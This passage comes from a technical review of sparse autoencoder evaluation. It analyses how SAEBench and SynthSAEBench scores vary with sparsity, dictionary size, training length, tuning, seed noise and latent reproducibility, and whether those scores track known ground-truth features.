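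A single L0 may not suit every latent in an SAE either. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, as if L0 were too low for some and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU avoids some of this by using a separate threshold for each latent, which would help to explain why it did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0. In SAEBench, BatchTopK beats JumpReLU on reconstruction when L0 is below 100, so the choice between the two depends on both the L0 and the metric.

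On synthetic data, the best L0 depends on what is measured. Chanin trained five kinds of SAE on data with known features, at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the latents' directions matched the true features equally well or slightly better, which fits the argument against low L0. But in four of the designs the latents fired less accurately, and only Matryoshka was most accurate in the middle of the range, at 25 to 30. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, attributes these changes in accuracy to a tradeoff in which latents at higher L0 miss their features less often but fire more often when the features are absent. Someone editing a model needs accurate directions, so they may want a higher L0 than someone detecting concepts.

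### Larger dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 4k to 65k latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every variant. Absorption worsened slightly for Matryoshka and more for the others. SCR fell for most variants but generally rose for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's advantage therefore grows with dictionary size, and a test on 4k SAEs would make that advantage look much less important.

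SAEBench calls Matryoshka the only design whose separation of concepts improves with dictionary size. But it also reports that spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores rose for ReLU between 16k and 65k latents, though ReLU started with the lowest scores. SCR can evidently improve with size without Matryoshka's nested losses.

Karvonen and colleagues extended the comparison to a million latents by testing Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16k to 1M at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In both models, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. All of these SAEs use JumpReLU, so we can't tell from them whether Matryoshka's advantage continues to grow. The layer also had a large effect. Unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested in each model, at every width, and sparse probing was better at later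 layers.

Chanin gives exact scores for two of the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. From 16k to 65k latents, automated interpretability rose from 0.820 to 0.839 and RAVEL from 0.696 to 0.706. One-latent sparse probing fell from 0.756 to 0.722 on SAEBench's original test but stayed at 0.763 on sae-probes, so even the direction of a width effect can depend on the tasks. The largest changes were in SCR and TPP, and these depended on N, the number of latents ablated:

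| | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 16k | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| SCR, 65k | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| TPP, 16k | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| TPP, 65k | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |

### Why SCR falls with size

Karvonen and colleagues consider two reasons for the fall in SCR: splitting and the fixed number of ablated latents, since 20 latents are a smaller share of 65k than of 16k. They conclude that the fixed number doesn't fully explain the fall, because SCR still fell for most variants when they varied the number from 5 to 500.

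However, that test used the same N for both sizes, so it still ablated four times as large a share of the latents in the smaller SAE. In Chanin's figures, ablating 5 latents in the 16k SAE gives an SCR of 0.215, and ablating the same share of the 65k SAE, 20 latents, gives 0.263. Ablating 20 latents in the 16k SAE gives 0.363, and ablating 100 in the 65k SAE gives 0.364. The larger SAE scores clearly higher on TPP in both comparisons. The fixed number of ablations therefore explains more of the decline than Karvonen and colleagues allow, at least for this pair.

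It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the small SAE's best SCR at any N is still higher, at 0.410 compared with 0.364 for the large one. The two SAEs are also standard releases that weren't matched for L0, so some of the difference may come from sparsity.

Splitting and the fixed number of ablations are closely related explanations, because if the larger SAE splits gender among more latents, ablating a fixed number of them will miss more of it. The larger SAE will be worse for someone who inspects 20 latents by hand, but an automated method that can ablate 100 may lose little.

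### What a fixed grid leaves out

The comparison across sizes also holds L0 fixed, which may put large SAEs at a disadvantage. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on a toy model with 50 features. The true L0 was 11 for all 50 features and 7.6 for the 25 most common, and these SAEs had the cleanest latents when their L0 was near 7.6. They conclude that the best L0 should generally be lower for narrower SAEs. If an L0 of 40 is about right for 4k latents, it may be too low for 65k. Absorption is worse at low L0, so some of the apparent harm from a larger dictionary may come from not raising L0 with it.

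Even at the best L0, the 25 latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own. This mixing is called hedging, and it is strongest in narrow SAEs, so going from 4k to 65k latents reduces it, although absorption increases. SAEBench measures absorption but not hedging, so it understates the flaws of small dictionaries.

Too little training may also cause some of the extra absorption in large SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, so a 65k SAE used about 16 times as much computation as a 4k one, but each of its latents had far fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 40, the average latent fires about 4.9 million times during training in a 4k SAE but only 305,000 times in a 65k SAE, and latents for rare concepts fire far less often. However, Gemma Scope shows similar trends with a different training recipe.

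### Training length

Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16k latents at several points in training, up to 500 million tokens. Many scores were close to their final level after 50 million tokens and improved only slowly after that. The researchers warn that small gains in a score may reflect large improvements in the latents, and that longer training may be worthwhile for larger dictionaries.

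Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for much longer, 1.5 billion tokens, and found that SCR and TPP did not always improve. With N = 10 and k = 50, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for BatchTopK but rose by 0.005 for Matryoshka. At those rates, an extra billion tokens would increase Matryoshka's lead by 0.07, almost as much as its whole lead over BatchTopK on SCR in Jin and colleagues' experiment (0.08). With N = 10, TPP rose during training for all four of Chanin's SAEs, but with N = 50 or more it fell for all four. He trained each SAE only once, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

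Chanin argues that more training should not make an SAE worse, and so attributes these declines to problems with the scores. But training rewards absorption, so a BatchTopK SAE might actually become worse at isolating concepts while its reconstruction improves. This would explain why SCR with N = 10 fell for BatchTopK but not for the Matryoshka SAE with k = 50, though it does not easily explain why Matryoshka's scores also fell at larger N.

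### Tuning each variant

SAEBench trains every variant with the same learning rate (0.0003), batch size and number of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also rescale the model's activations before training, so that the same settings are more likely to work across layers and models. Sharing settings rules out many accidental differences between variants, but the settings may not suit every variant equally well.

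ReLU's rank on absorption changed after the beta, which showed how much the training recipe can matter. Papers also use the name JumpReLU for quite different recipes. The version in *Sparse but Wrong* comes from Anthropic and, unlike the original, lets the sparsity penalty adjust the other weights as well as the thresholds. It replaces the count of active latents with a smooth approximation and adds a loss to revive dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained it with a learning rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.0003 for BatchTopK. This version's strong probing results at high L0 may therefore not apply to SAEBench's JumpReLU SAEs.

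*SynthSAEBench* returned to the original JumpReLU method and retuned it for synthetic data. After the retuning, JumpReLU and BatchTopK had almost the same firing accuracy at L0 values of 20 and 25, and similar scores for reconstruction and recovered directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's changed auxiliary loss also produced better Matryoshka SAEs than the standard one, especially at low L0. Matryoshka's results still dropped at the lowest L0 values, which they attribute to the remaining dead latents rather than the nested design. A Matryoshka SAE trained with the standard loss may therefore score below what the design can achieve. They describe no similar improvements for ReLU or BatchTopK, so the ranking on their benchmark may partly reflect how much work went into each variant.

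Equal tuning effort could mean giving every variant the same number of trial runs. A simple version would test three learning rates for each of SAEBench's seven variants at six L0 values, for a total of 126 SAEs. Training them would cost about $21, by Karvonen's estimate of one dollar for six SAEs with 16k latents. The full test suite takes 110 minutes per SAE, so scoring them all would take 231 hours on one graphics card. Testing would account for most of the cost, which a team could reduce by using two or three of the faster tests to choose settings.

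Giving each variant the same number of tuning trials would still not be entirely fair. TopK has few settings besides k, while Matryoshka also needs prefix sizes and weights, so three trials cover much less of Matryoshka's possible settings. The result also depends on which score the team uses for tuning. If Bussmann and colleagues had judged by absorption alone, they might have kept the Matryoshka version they dropped. It would be fairer to choose settings on one layer and report results on another, using newly trained SAEs.

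Matryoshka's lead on absorption at the usual L0 would probably remain in such a test, since it is very large and Jin and colleagues found it with their own training setup. The order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU is much less certain, because it already changes with L0, which score is used and the JumpReLU recipe.

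## Noise from evaluation runs and training seeds

Two SAEs with the same L0, dictionary size and training recipe can score differently by chance. SAEBench's tests sample texts and train probes at random, so scoring the same SAE twice gives slightly different results (reseed noise). Training is also random, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different SAEs, whose scores also vary (training-seed noise). Chanin measured both kinds of noise.

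### Scoring the same SAE five times

To measure reseed noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a different seed and recomputing all activations each time. The SAE never changed, so any spread in the results comes from the test itself.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
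| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
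| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies to two SAEs that a team has scored once each. If they are equally good, reseed noise will produce a gap this large only 5% of the time. To derive it, let σ be the standard deviation of a single score. The difference between two independent scores has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known, 95% of the differences would fall within 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.77σ. But five runs give only an estimate of σ, called s, which may be too low. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776 (for five runs, which leave four degrees of freedom):

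smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For SCR with N = 10, this is 3.93 × 0.008, or 0.031. The estimate is still rough, because with five runs the true σ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times s.

At N = 10, TPP has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04. A single run therefore can't distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero.

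RAVEL's cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Their average, the disentangle score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001, compared with the roughly 0.013 expected if the two varied independently. They must therefore move in opposite directions, presumably because a mask that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more. One run is enough to compare disentangle scores, but comparing cause or isolation scores separately takes several.

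Chanin also reports each standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, which makes SCR and TPP look far noisier than the probing scores. The figure is 23% for TPP with N = 50, compared with 1.2% for one-latent sparse probing. This comparison is a little unfair, because random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task already scores 0.5, while SCR and TPP start from zero. Comparing the noise with the differences between SAEs is more useful. Between the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope SAEs, SCR with N = 10 fell by 0.113, more than three times its smallest reliable difference, while one-latent sparse probing fell by 0.034, slightly less than the smallest reliable difference for that metric.

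### What repeated runs buy

Averaging several runs of each SAE reduces the noise. With S runs each, Chanin gives the smallest reliable difference as

t × s × √(2/S)

where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, because both sets of runs help to estimate the noise. He says that this comes to roughly 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives larger values:

- For three runs, 2.776 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.27.
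- For five runs, 2.306 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.46.

The published figures are what the formula gives without the 2 under the square root, so they are probably a slip. They would make a team too confident, as these corrected values show:

| | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

With the published multipliers, the five-run values would be 0.008 and 0.021. The correction doesn't affect the 0.034 drop in one-latent sparse probing. That drop is between five-run averages, for which the smallest reliable difference is about 0.013, so it is larger than reseed noise would explain.

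These values may not apply to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, and writes that the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two. This is true for SCR with N = 10, but in his results the standard deviation of some other scores varies much more. For TPP with N = 50, it ranges from 0.003 on the Llama SAE to 0.025 on the 16k Gemma SAE, so the smallest reliable difference ranges from 0.012 to 0.098. For SCR with N = 500, the standard deviation ranges from 0.007 to 0.060. A team that relies on one of these scores should measure the noise on its own SAEs.

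The audit does not cover unlearning or absorption, the score on which Matryoshka's lead is largest. The best evidence on absorption is still Jin and colleagues' comparison, in which the intervals from five training runs per design did not overlap.

### Training the same design again

Chanin tested how a design would score if a team trained it again, which reseed noise does not measure. He used Matryoshka SAEs that draw prefix lengths at random at every training step, in addition to the full dictionary, instead of using fixed prefixes. He varied only the number of lengths drawn, from one to four, which is the kind of setting that teams often tune. Every SAE had 32,768 latents and k = 100, and was trained on 300 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He trained each of the four settings with three seeds and scored nine checkpoints from each of the 12 runs.

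He then split the variance of each score into three parts, for the setting, the training seed and the checkpoint. A smaller example, with two settings, two seeds and two checkpoints, shows how this works:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Setting B | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.76 |

- The setting part is the variance between the averages of A and B (0.73 and 0.76), which is 0.00045.
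- The seed part is the variance between seeds within a setting (0.71 and 0.75 for A, 0.74 and 0.78 for B), which averages 0.0008.
- The checkpoint part is the variance within a single run, which is 0.0002.

The setting accounts for 31% of the total of 0.00145, the seed for 55% and the checkpoint for 14%. B is better in this example, but a team that trained each setting once might get 0.75 for A and 0.74 for B and choose A.

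Here are some of the results from the real experiment:

| Score | Setting | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
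| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Chanin treats a setting share above 20% as reliable, because pure noise exceeded that level in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20%, counting each value of k or N as a separate score. Four of the seven are basic measurements that come with the reconstruction test: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. Changing the seed affected one-latent sparse probing, the version that SAEBench emphasizes, far more than changing the setting did.

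Even seven may be too many. The simulations treated all 108 values of a score as independent, but the nine checkpoints from one run are all affected by the same seed. Each setting's average also rests on only three seeds, so even if the settings made no difference, the setting part would still be about a third as large as the seed part, on average. For SCR with N = 20, that would be about 23%, more than the 15% observed, so that score provides no evidence of a difference. For RAVEL disentangle, it would be about 9%. The observed 25% is higher, but according to a standard F-test, a ratio that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. For both sae-probes scores, that probability is below 1%.

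The checkpoint part has the opposite problem, because it includes real improvement during training. This is why squared error has a setting share of only 39%, even though the four settings ranked in the same order for all three seeds.

Chanin also checked which setting came first on each seed. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with N = 10 and one-latent sparse probing, each of the three seeds had a different winner. If the winners were picked at random from the four settings, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%, which would be about 13 scores. Chance alone could therefore produce this result, so it isn't separate evidence against those nine scores.

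The nine scores with the same winner on every seed are more informative, since only about two of the 34 scores would show this if winners were random. Several of the nine measure reconstruction, though, so they are not independent. The best setting also varies among them: drawing one prefix length per step wins on the reconstruction scores, while drawing two wins on sae-probes with k = 5.

### Do the scores agree with each other?

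If several scores rank the SAEs in the same order, noise in any one of them matters less. Chanin measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. He left out any score that varied more between checkpoints than between SAEs.

Among the four Matryoshka settings, the average correlation between scores was 0.08, so the settings' order on one score barely predicts their order on another. The correlation was −0.4 even between two versions of the same test, sparse probing with k = 1 and with k = 10.

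Agreement was better among four clearly different SAEs, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with k = 50 and k = 100 that Chanin trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The average correlation was 0.44, which is still far from a common ranking. With four SAEs, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the best SAE on one score ranks third on the other.

He also compared the spread between these four SAEs with the jumps between checkpoints, after removing each run's overall trend. The spread was 14 times as large as the jumps for squared error, 5 to 7 times for sae-probes, 4.2 times for one-latent sparse probing, 1.8 times for automated interpretability and less than twice for TPP with N = 10.

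This panel had only one training seed per SAE, so some of the spread between the four may be due to chance in training. Some of the agreement between scores may be too, since an SAE from a lucky run could do well on several scores at once. The evidence that SAEBench can rank clearly different SAEs is therefore weaker than the evidence that it ranks similar ones unreliably. The correlations for the similar SAEs also come from a single seed, but the three-seed analysis supports the same conclusion.

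### The best of ten equal SAEs

The reseed test shows how much a team can gain by luck when it tries many settings and reports the best. With normally distributed scores, the best of ten equally good SAEs will score, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above their true level:

| | True score | Expected best of ten | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.126 | 0.032 |

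On TPP, the team's SAE would appear to have improved by a third when it was no better. Both gains are smaller than the smallest reliable differences (0.031 and 0.083), so a careful team would usually dismiss them. But those values assume that the team chose its two SAEs before seeing any scores. If it instead compares the highest-scoring of ten SAEs with an equally good baseline, and knows the noise well enough to use 2.77 standard deviations as the cutoff, its lead will exceed that cutoff about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate chosen in advance.

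These calculations also understate the problem, because they include only reseed noise. A team that tries ten settings trains ten SAEs, so each score also includes noise from training. If the two sources of noise are independent and training adds as much variance as evaluation does, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, and the expected gains become 0.017 for SCR and 0.046 for TPP. Choosing the best checkpoint from each run would increase these gains further.

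Scoring the winning SAE again with a new evaluation seed removes only the luck in evaluation. The SAE may also have had a lucky training run that made it really better on the test. Someone who just needs one good SAE can keep it, but a claim that its design is better requires training new SAEs of that design with different seeds.

### Different seeds learn different latents

SAEs from two training runs can also get the same score with different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of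 at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,000 latents, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

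Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well, with a score of 0.865. Yet the most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't mean that another run would produce the same latent.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that perfect agreement is unrealistic but argue that researchers should measure consistency and try to improve it. If latents change with every run, researchers must reinterpret them each time, and any explanation built on them is hard to replicate. They propose PW-MCC, which pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one and averages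 the absolute cosine similarity of their decoder directions. It reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16k latents on Pythia-160M.

The average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with the 42%, because that average can include many poor matches and PW-MCC doesn't use the encoder. The SAEs also differed in size and in the part of the model they were trained on. Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

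Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK more consistent than ReLU with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, even at matched sparsity. One possible reason is that the ReLU SAEs in the first study had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency.

Later evidence mostly supports ReLU. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. For TopK with k = 64, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. For ReLU at a similar L0, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. About 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after training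 on 10 billion tokens.

But consistency can't replace the other scores. In a synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues with twice as many latents as true features, the SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly (0.95 on the same scale) but matched each other less well (0.77), because each run could end up with any of several good matches. Runs can also all learn the same flawed latent, such as "mammal except pig", because training rewards absorption.

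### Does it matter which latents change?

Most unstable latents have little effect on the model, which limits the problem they cause. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents and found that removing stable ones affected the model far more, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely those fire. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. As a group, unstable latents also covered much the same space of directions in every run, so two SAEs may represent the same space with different individual latents.

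A small set of latents is an important exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much ablating them worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This happens because a few enormous activation values put 97% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction with many different combinations of latents whose components in other directions cancel out, and the combination differs from seed to seed. Removing one latent upsets the cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse. Such latents make up only about 1% of those that ever fire, so random groups would mostly miss them.

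A small L1 penalty fixes much of this, because it discourages the larger activations that latents need when they cancel each other out. When Delisle and Tan added one to TopK, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. The problem is much milder in Gemma-2-2B, SAEBench's main model, where about 80% of the top 50 TopK latents recurred without any penalty. Results on Gemma-2-2B may therefore overstate how reproducible important latents are in other models.

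Two latents that match closely in direction may still do different things, because they may fire at different times. Li (2026) tested this on vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablating a latent and, separately, its match from another seed. The two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first in 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

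These differences barely affect SAEBench scores. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the latents that recurred most often across runs, trained it briefly, and compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE. One-latent sparse probing rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and SCR with N = 20 fell from 0.269 to 0.258. Both changes are within the reseed noise that Chanin measured on a GPT-2 SAE. Automated interpretability improved by more than the noise, from 0.818 to 0.850, but TPP with N = 20 fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

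The amount of training data shows the same gap between scores and latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token level at 25 million tokens, and several other scores showed no steady improvement with more data. The latents continued to change, however. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, these shares of latents in the smaller runs on Gemma-2-2B matched the 500-million-token SAE:

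| | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Different seeds probably didn't cause these mismatches. In two of the three example pairs in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. With different seeds, the overlap might be even lower. The comparison also doesn't include a second 500-million-token run with a new seed, which would show how much overlap to expect between two SAEs trained on all the data. Without that baseline, the 29% overlap doesn't measure how far the BatchTopK SAE is from a fully trained one, but it does show that an SAE can come close to the full-data scores with mostly different latents.

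## Whether the scores track known features

A noise-free score can still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires activations whose underlying features are known, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench provides a large supply of artificial ones. In his audit, Chanin used them to check whether SAEBench scores rise when an SAE recovers the features better.

### How SynthSAEBench works

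SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The generator builds an activation in four steps:

1. It draws which features are present. The most common has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and weak random correlations make some pairs occur together more or less often than chance would.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has four children and the branches go three levels down. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two siblings never occur together. "Golden retriever" would need "dog", for instance, and "dog" would rule out "bird".
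3. It gives each feature that is present a strength, which averages between 4 and 5. A child gets a higher strength when its parent is strong.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, plus a constant.

A typical activation contains 34 features. The 16,384 feature directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbor averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

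They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, since a language model presumably has more features than any SAE has latents. Such an SAE should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

Two measures show how well it does. GT-MCC pairs each latent with a different feature, chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity within pairs. A perfect SAE gets 1, while random directions would get about 0.15. GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction matches best, and combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches):

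F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations, and its latent fires on 120, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. GT-F1 is the average F1 over all latents.

### Which designs recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. For most designs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on a chart.

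Matryoshka SAEs came first on both GT-MCC and GT-F1, although they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between and nearly tied. Matryoshka SAEs show the same pattern on SAEBench.

Even Matryoshka's GT-F1 peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs miss. The comparison favors the probes, because each had a firing threshold tuned to maximize its F1, whereas a latent counts as firing at any value above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds similarly might close part of the gap.

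To see why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions mean more accidental overlap between features. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better even though its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell, while the other designs reconstructed worse. This is strong evidence that Matching Pursuit improves its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap instead of finding the features.

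One of the ranking's two exceptions is Matryoshka's drop at the lowest L0, which seems to come from dead latents. Most of these latents still fire occasionally, which suggests that training settled on a poor solution.

The other exception appears when a feature's strength varies widely. With a standard deviation of up to 10, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty had the best GT-MCC of any design, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. GT-F1 fell for every design in this test, but part of the fall may come from how the benchmark defines firing. With a mean strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths would be negative. The generator sets these to zero but, by the published definition, still counts the feature as present, even though no SAE could detect it.

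Matryoshka also has an advantage here that it would not have on a language model. Its prefixes have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three match the number of features in the top three levels of the trees. Matryoshka still came first when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used deeper trees with two children per feature, so it doesn't need an exact match at every level. But that test still had 128 trees, and none of the published variations removes the hierarchy, which Matryoshka was designed to handle.

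### A second team finds a different order

In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, where the features had no hierarchy or correlations, Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only three features.

They then trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent, without the one-to-one pairing that GT-MCC uses.

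| | Variance explained, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so its first place contradicts nothing in their results. Matryoshka's last place does.

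The reason may be that the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained badly, perhaps with many dead latents. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, but here it explains about ten points less of the variance at k = 20. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic experiment, not the ones that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned for this benchmark, and they don't report the spread across seeds.

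The original ranking is better supported because it comes from five seeds and more careful tuning. But Matryoshka's lead on known features did not hold under a different training recipe, so it is much less certain than the tiny spread between seeds suggests.

### Do SAEBench scores rise with recovery?

For his audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, one for each combination of five designs and seven L0 values. He also built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests:

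- Sparse probing has 92 tasks, such as "is feature 1,347 present?" Some tasks combine two or three features, because a concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter.
- TPP has 60 groups of four sibling features, which take the place of professions.
- SCR has 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees. One is the target and the other is the misleading cue.

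Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so he could not test them this way. He also did not build a separate version of sae-probes, which did well in the audit because its scores have low noise and distinguish between SAEs.

The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of recovery, for features that the SAEs should have learned. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure.

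| Score | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
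| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

#### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tracks the known features best overall. Although it uses only the encoder, it tracks GT-MCC, which compares decoder directions, more closely than it tracks GT-F1. Chanin attributes this to the probe being able to set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often lowers the probing score only slightly.

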